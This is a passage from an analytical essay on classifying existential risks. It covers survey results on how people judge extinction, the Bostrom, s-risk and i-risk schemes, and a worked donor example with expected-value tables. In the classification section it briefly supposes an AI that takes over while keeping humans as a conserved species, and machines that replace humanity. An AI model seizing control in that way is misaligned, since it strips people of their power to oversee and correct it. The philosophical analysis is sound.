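Parfit expected few people to share his view that extinction would be far worse than a war that killed 99% of people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether he was right with 1,251 British participants. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

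Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying from best to worst. Those who put them in that order then said which of the two differences was greater. The researchers called extinction "uniquely bad" for anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100%. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans:

| Version | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
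|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they get no further information. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term, which fits the higher figures for zebras and sterility, though the American result for sterility could have been due to chance. The reminder roughly doubled the proportion in both countries, even though it included no assurance that the future would be good.

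The largest change came when the researchers told participants that the future would be good, with no more war, crime or depression. But they also told them that humanity was guaranteed to recover from the 80% catastrophe, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect came from happiness alone. A cleaner test would promise the same recovery in every version and vary only how good life was afterwards.

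People who work on existential risk or care most about it answer differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Even without further information, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. The figure for Oxford students was 37%, rising to 77% in the version with the better future. Polls of specialists may therefore reflect unusual values as well as unusual knowledge, especially if the specialists have to judge what would be "extremely bad".

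The American and Oxford studies were replications by the original team, and independent ones are hard to find. Coleman and colleagues, including Caviola, repeated only a simpler question from the 2019 paper. In their American and Chinese samples, 66–70% of people considered extinction within a century bad, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier study. The Future of Life Institute's 2019 article on the original experiments, *The psychology of existential risk*, warns that lay views on the subject "may be relatively unstable".

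None of the versions included survival under a permanent dictatorship or in a world that never progressed, so the experiments don't test Bostrom's claim that such futures are comparable in seriousness to extinction. They suggest that many people judge extinction partly by the future it would prevent. If so, those people might also object to losing that future in other ways.

### The classes without estimates

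No survey or forecasting tournament seems to have produced separate probabilities for permanent stagnation, flawed realisation, subsequent ruination or s-risks. The available estimates are mostly individual judgements, such as the guesses by 80,000 Hours and DiGiovanni about the worst s-risks. Ord estimated a chance of about one in two that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to its best possible future. The other half combines extinction, collapse, dystopia and wasted potential.

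MacAskill's pessimism about flourishing implies a high probability of something like flawed realisation. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, at least a 50% chance of achieving less than 10% of what it could, the probability that it survives but falls this far short is at least 40%. That is much higher than the usual figures for existential risk, but people might still be able to improve some of these futures, so not all of them would meet Bostrom's definition.

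The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast bears on stagnation, but democracies can recover, and a few authoritarian countries are not a world government. Estimating the risk of permanent stagnation would also require the chance that such regimes spread everywhere, last indefinitely and keep technology short of maturity.

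A survey could start by asking the same people about both extinction and existential catastrophe. If someone answered 6% and 16%, the other classes would together account for 10 percentage points, provided every extinction they had in mind was also an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, since machines that replaced humanity could create a good future. Subtraction would not work for s-risks, because some of them leave humanity's potential almost intact. Researchers would have to ask about s-risks directly and say how much suffering counts.

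## The same futures and actions under each scheme

Even a survey that asked about every class would give confusing results if people put the same future in different classes. The table sorts eight futures, all permanent. "None" means the future does not belong to any class in that scheme.

| Future | 2002 class | 2013 class | S-risk? | I-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Bang, if sudden | Human extinction | No | No |
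| Permanent collapse | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | No | Probably not |
| Stable tyranny before technological maturity | Crunch or shriek | Permanent stagnation | Possibly | Probably |
| Stable tyranny after technological maturity | Crunch or shriek | Flawed realisation, if dismal | Possibly | Probably |
| Unconscious machine civilisation | Bang, shriek or whimper | Flawed realisation | No | No |
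| Vast happy future with a small suffering part | None | None | Yes | No |
| Comfortable people without purpose | Crunch, shriek or none | Permanent stagnation, flawed realisation or none | No | Yes |
| Permanent 5% loss of value | None | None | Only if the loss consists of suffering | Only if the loss is one of purpose |

### Where the classes differ

The two tyrannies have the same entry in the 2002 column because that scheme separates crunches from shrieks by whether humanity reaches posthumanity, not by whether it reaches technological maturity. A regime that stops its subjects from enhancing themselves is a crunch, however advanced its machines are. Bostrom gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known example of a crunch. In the 2013 scheme, such a regime would move from permanent stagnation to flawed realisation when it reached technological maturity, even if its subjects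 noticed no difference.

None of these names shows how bad the tyranny is. As MacAskill and Assadi point out in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a society under a permanent dictator could be anything from the worst to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. A technologically mature dictatorship that governed very well might not be a flawed realisation, while one that tortured its subjects on many planets would also be an s-risk.

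A tyranny confined to Earth might still be an s-risk. If it ruled ten billion people for a million years, and each lived for a century, it would have 10¹⁴ subjects, roughly a thousand times the number of people born so far. Their suffering could easily exceed all human suffering to date. But Daniel's threshold is all suffering on Earth so far, including hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering, so whether the tyranny would qualify depends on how much animals have suffered.

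A permanent collapse would leave too few people for an s-risk in Daniel's sense. The Ikigai Podcast describes s-risks more loosely, as the likelihood that people survive but suffer more, and a collapse would probably fit that description. It is less likely to be an i-risk, because people who must grow their own food and care for each other without machines have plenty to give them purpose. Anyone who judged futures only by purpose might therefore prefer the collapsed world to the comfortable one. Ziesche and Yampolskiy present i-risks as complementing x-risks and s-risks, which avoids that conclusion because a future can be free of one kind of risk and still be terrible.

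In the 2002 scheme, the unconscious machine civilisation is a whimper if posthumans gradually evolve into it, and a bang or a shriek if machines suddenly kill everyone. In the 2013 scheme it is a flawed realisation in all three cases, which is an improvement because the result is the same. A few human survivors would not change much. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an AI that takes over but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people conserve giant pandas, and still count this as an existential catastrophe. The survivors might well have lost their purpose too, which would add an i-risk.

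A future in which people are comfortable but have no purpose is hard to classify for a different reason. It would not look catastrophic, and Convergence Analysis asks whether an existential catastrophe has to. If the people never became posthuman, it would be a crunch no matter how happy they were. If they were posthuman and had reached maturity, the classification would depend on how much purpose matters to a good life.

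The vast happy future may be the best in the table, but it is the only one with a definite "yes" in the s-risk column. If happiness and suffering count equally, the suffering in Althaus and Gloor's example from the Center on Long-Term Risk reduces the value of the future by only one part in ten billion. A permanent 5% loss is 500 million times larger, yet it has no label unless it consists of suffering or lost purpose. People who think no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering would consider the suffering in the example worse than the 5% loss, and would have good reason to want a separate name for it.

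### Three actions

Suppose that humanity has only four possible futures, with the following fictional values and probabilities, and that a donor can pay for one of three projects:

- *Shelters* reduce the chance of extinction by two percentage points. Those two points go to the other three futures in proportion to their existing probabilities, because shelters save people without changing what they do afterwards.
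- *Worst-case prevention* moves one point from the hellish future to extinction. An AI that shut down before it could cause suffering on a large scale might do this.
- *Better institutions* move two points from the flawed future to the good one, perhaps by making it easier for a surviving civilisation to correct its mistakes.

| Future | Value | No project | Shelters | Worst-case prevention | Better institutions |
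|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +100 | 40% | 41% | 40% | 42% |
| Flawed | +10 | 35% | 35.875% | 35% | 33% |
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| Hellish | −100 | 5% | 5.125% | 4% | 5% |
| **Expected value** | | **38.5** | **39.46** | **39.5** | **40.3** |

Better institutions are the best choice, with a gain of 1.8. Worst-case prevention gains 1.0 and shelters gain 0.96. But the order changes if the donor uses a different measure:

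| Measure | Shelters | Worst-case prevention | Better institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with the hellish future at −100 | +0.96 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Expected value, with the hellish future at −1,000 | −0.16 | +10 | +1.8 |
| Chance of avoiding extinction | +2 points | −1 point | 0 |
| Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe | +1 point | 0 | +2 points |
| Chance of avoiding the hellish future | −0.125 points | +1 point | 0 |

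A donor who wants only to avoid extinction will choose shelters. The donor counts both percentage points in full, although only one goes to the good future and the other goes mostly to the flawed one. To this donor, better institutions seem useless because they help only if humanity survives, and worst-case prevention seems harmful because it replaces hell with extinction.

Under maxipok, better institutions rank first, as they do by the original expected values. If the flawed future counts as an existential catastrophe, only the good future is an OK outcome, so shelters get credit for one point and institutions for two. Worst-case prevention gets none because it replaces one existential catastrophe with another, although its expected value is slightly higher than that of shelters.

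A maxipok donor's choice between projects therefore depends on whether the flawed future counts as an existential catastrophe. Under Greaves's definition, the loss has to be a large enough fraction of what extinction would destroy. Extinction would reduce the expected value from 38.5 to zero, and the flawed future would reduce it to 10, a loss 74% as large. The flawed future is a catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but an OK outcome if the threshold is 90%. At 90%, shelters raise the chance of an OK outcome by 1.875 points and better institutions do not raise it at all, so the donor would switch from institutions to shelters without learning anything new about either project.

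The s-risk label can be just as misleading if it covers futures that are good overall. Suppose the good future spans many galaxies and contains a small proportion of suffering, as in Althaus and Gloor's example. That future then counts as an s-risk too, so the total chance of an s-risk is 45% rather than 5%. Better institutions would raise it to 47%. Someone trying to minimise the probability of any s-risk would oppose those institutions, even though they would make the best future more likely and leave the chance of hell unchanged.

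If the hellish future is worth −1,000 and the probabilities stay the same, worst-case prevention gains ten times as much as before. Shelters become harmful because the average value of survival falls from about +48 to about −8.

Shelters become harmful when the hellish future is worse than −870. Worst-case prevention overtakes better institutions much earlier, at −180, and overtakes shelters at about −97. The original difference between worst-case prevention and shelters is therefore too small to matter in practice. If the hellish future were worth −90, shelters would come out slightly ahead.

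### Probability, tractability and cost

Probability matters as much as value. In the example, worst-case prevention removes a fifth of the chance of hell. If that chance started at only 0.5%, it would fall by 0.1 percentage points. The gain would be 0.1 with hell at −100 and 1.0 with hell at −1,000, so better institutions would be the best choice in both cases. Even if the worst s-risks are easier to reduce than extinction, as DiGiovanni thinks possible, the label doesn't establish whether this makes up for their lower probability.

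In 2002 Bostrom had already written that, other things being equal, a risk is more serious if it has a substantial probability and people can significantly change that probability. But his grid of scope and severity left out both probability and tractability, so a risk that people could halve and one that nobody could affect could share a box. He did consider tractability when he set priorities, writing that people could safely leave hostile aliens to future generations because nothing could be done about them now.

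How much a project achieves also depends on what happens afterwards. The example assumes that people who emerge from shelters are as likely as anyone else to build a good future. If they always built the flawed one, shelters would gain only 0.2, even though they would save just as many people.

Costs can change the order again. Suppose shelters cost $1 billion, worst-case prevention $100 million and better institutions $5 billion. Their gains per $100 million are then about 0.1, 1.0 and 0.04, so better institutions, which have the largest total gain, are the worst value for money. Bostrom made a similar point in a note on promoting peace and democracy. He thought these goals were obviously worthy, but that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risk and would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace.

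These ratios apply only to the projects as described. Spending ten times as much on worst-case prevention could not achieve ten times as much, because the probability of hell can fall by at most five percentage points. The next $100 million would probably achieve less than the first.

MacAskill therefore needed more than a label to argue for improving futures in which humanity survives. Forethought's *Better Futures* bases its main case for this work on scale, neglectedness and tractability, and separately discusses personal fit, or how well the work suits the person doing it. The series also lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction among the ways to steer humanity's trajectory. A programme to prevent nuclear war could appear under both that heading and existential risk, and its costs and effects would be the same.

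### Moral weights

The donor may have changed hell's value from −100 to −1,000 because they learned that it would contain ten times as much suffering, or because they decided that suffering matters ten times as much. In the second case, every future that contains suffering needs a new value. Suppose the good future's +100 consisted of 105 units of happiness minus five of suffering. It would now be worth only +55. Better institutions would then gain 0.9 instead of 1.8, and shelters would lose about 0.6 instead of 0.16.

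Donors may also be unsure which weight is right. Someone who gave 90% probability to the view that hell is worth −100 and 10% to the view that it is worth −1,000 could use the average, −190. Worst-case prevention would then gain 1.9 and narrowly beat better institutions. It would come out ahead at any probability above about 9% for the more pessimistic view.

That calculation assumes that the good future is better than extinction by the same amount on both views. MacAskill and Assadi list several other ways to put moral theories on a common scale in *Beyond Existential Risk*. One is to make the difference between the best and worst outcomes equally large on every theory. The difference is 200 on the first view and 1,100 on the second, so every value on the second view is divided by 5.5. With the same 90% and 10% probabilities, the gain is now about 1.65 from better institutions and about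 1.1 from worst-case prevention. The donor's choice would change only if the probability of the pessimistic view were above about 35%, rather than 9%.

MacAskill and Assadi note that philosophers disagree about the right method, and even about whether such comparisons mean anything. Althaus and Gloor mention an alternative in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, which is to imagine a "moral parliament" where different moral views have votes. They expect that reducing suffering would get many votes and therefore a significant share of resources. This keeps one view from deciding how to spend the entire budget just because its numbers are larger, but someone still has to decide how many votes each view gets.

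Doing several projects together can also reduce disagreement. A donor who cares greatly about suffering, and so values hell at −1,000, would oppose shelters because survival would have a negative expected value. But if worst-case prevention came first, the expected value of the future would rise from −6.5 to +3.5, and shelters would add about 0.09 instead of subtracting 0.16. This donor could support both projects, as long as shelters did not go ahead without worst-case prevention.

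The donor who puts hell at −100 has a reason to agree, because worst-case prevention raises the gain from shelters from 0.96 to 1.0. Daniel expected people who cared about the far future to keep different priorities, some working on extinction and others on s-risks. He hoped they would compare their "maps of the territory" and find a way to handle any remaining disagreements. The donors in this example could also fund each other's projects.

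### What a new class adds to the calculation

The example included a flawed future and a hellish future from the start. Someone who thought only about extinction might have begun with just two possibilities, a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of a good future. Shelters would then seem to gain 2.0, and that person would have no reason to consider the other projects.

If the same person learns that survival could also lead to a flawed future and splits the 80% equally between good and flawed, the gain from shelters falls to 1.1. Better institutions move into first place with a gain of 1.8. Worst-case prevention would still seem slightly harmful, because it would appear to replace a flawed future with extinction, and its value becomes clear only when hell has a separate row.

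New classes of risk can help people set priorities mainly by reminding them to ask how likely an outcome is and what anyone can do about it. The classes do not answer these questions, but without the reminder people may leave the outcome out of their calculations, which in effect gives it a probability of zero.

Adding a row does not always help. Suppose that five of the flawed future's 35 percentage points belong to a future in which people are comfortable but lack purpose. If that future is also worth +10 and is affected by the same projects, listing it separately changes nothing. If it is worth +70, the gain from shelters rises from 0.96 to about 1.04, and a project that restored purpose in one of those five percentage points would gain 0.3. The i-risk label is useful to a donor only if the future it names differs in value or in which projects affect it.

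Sorting actions can reveal similarities that sorting outcomes may hide. The forum post *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* summarises work by Alexandrie and Eden, who group together actions that mainly affect how many people exist or how long they live, rather than how well they live. Preventing extinction and giving out malaria bed nets both belong to this group. Alexandrie and Eden call Parfit's reasoning about lost future generations the "long-run argument", and say it has driven cost-effectiveness studies of asteroids, climate change and pandemics. A donor who uses this argument to support shelters should also ask how many descendants the people saved by bed nets will have. Donors are less likely to make that comparison when shelters are classed as existential risk and bed nets as global health.

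Bostrom treated existential risks as a special category partly for practical reasons. Humanity cannot learn to prevent extinction by trial and error, because it cannot try again. Reducing the risk is also a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Future generations have an interest in the outcome but cannot contribute. These features suggest that governments will do too little unless they find a way to share the work.

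The same reasons apply to several other rows of the table. A permanent tyranny may leave nobody free to correct the mistake, and the victims of an s-risk may not exist when the decisive choices are made. The argument is weaker for comfortable people who have lost their purpose, if they can still change how they live. Like an existential catastrophe, a permanent 5% loss allows no second attempt, though it is far less severe. If the aim is to find problems that existing institutions will neglect, permanence may be a better guide than the size of the loss.

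Bostrom also left a space for "something unforeseen" in every class. This is easier when classes describe outcomes, since people can imagine humanity failing to recover from a disaster without knowing what the disaster would be. But an outcome that is easy to imagine may also seem more likely than it is. Bostrom suspected that films and novels lead people to overestimate the likelihood of disasters that make a good story, such as robot invasions, and underestimate that of disasters that would be dull to watch. A name as vivid as "hell" could have a similar effect. He suggested giving more credence to boring possibilities, which would include a permanent 5% loss.

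Labels can change how tractable a problem is, because they affect who is willing to work on it. In the 2025 forum symposium that Tremlett introduced, a participant, OscarD, argued that preventing extinction would attract a broader coalition than improving the long-term future in other ways. Wider support would make work on extinction more tractable but also make work on values more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing.

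Suppose wide public support allowed the shelter programme to achieve twice as much for the same money. Its gain would rise to about 1.9, just above the gain from better institutions. But if governments were going to build the shelters anyway, an extra donation might add almost nothing, and the donor would do better to pay for the institutions. A project's popularity can therefore be a reason for a government to choose it and for a private donor to choose a different one.
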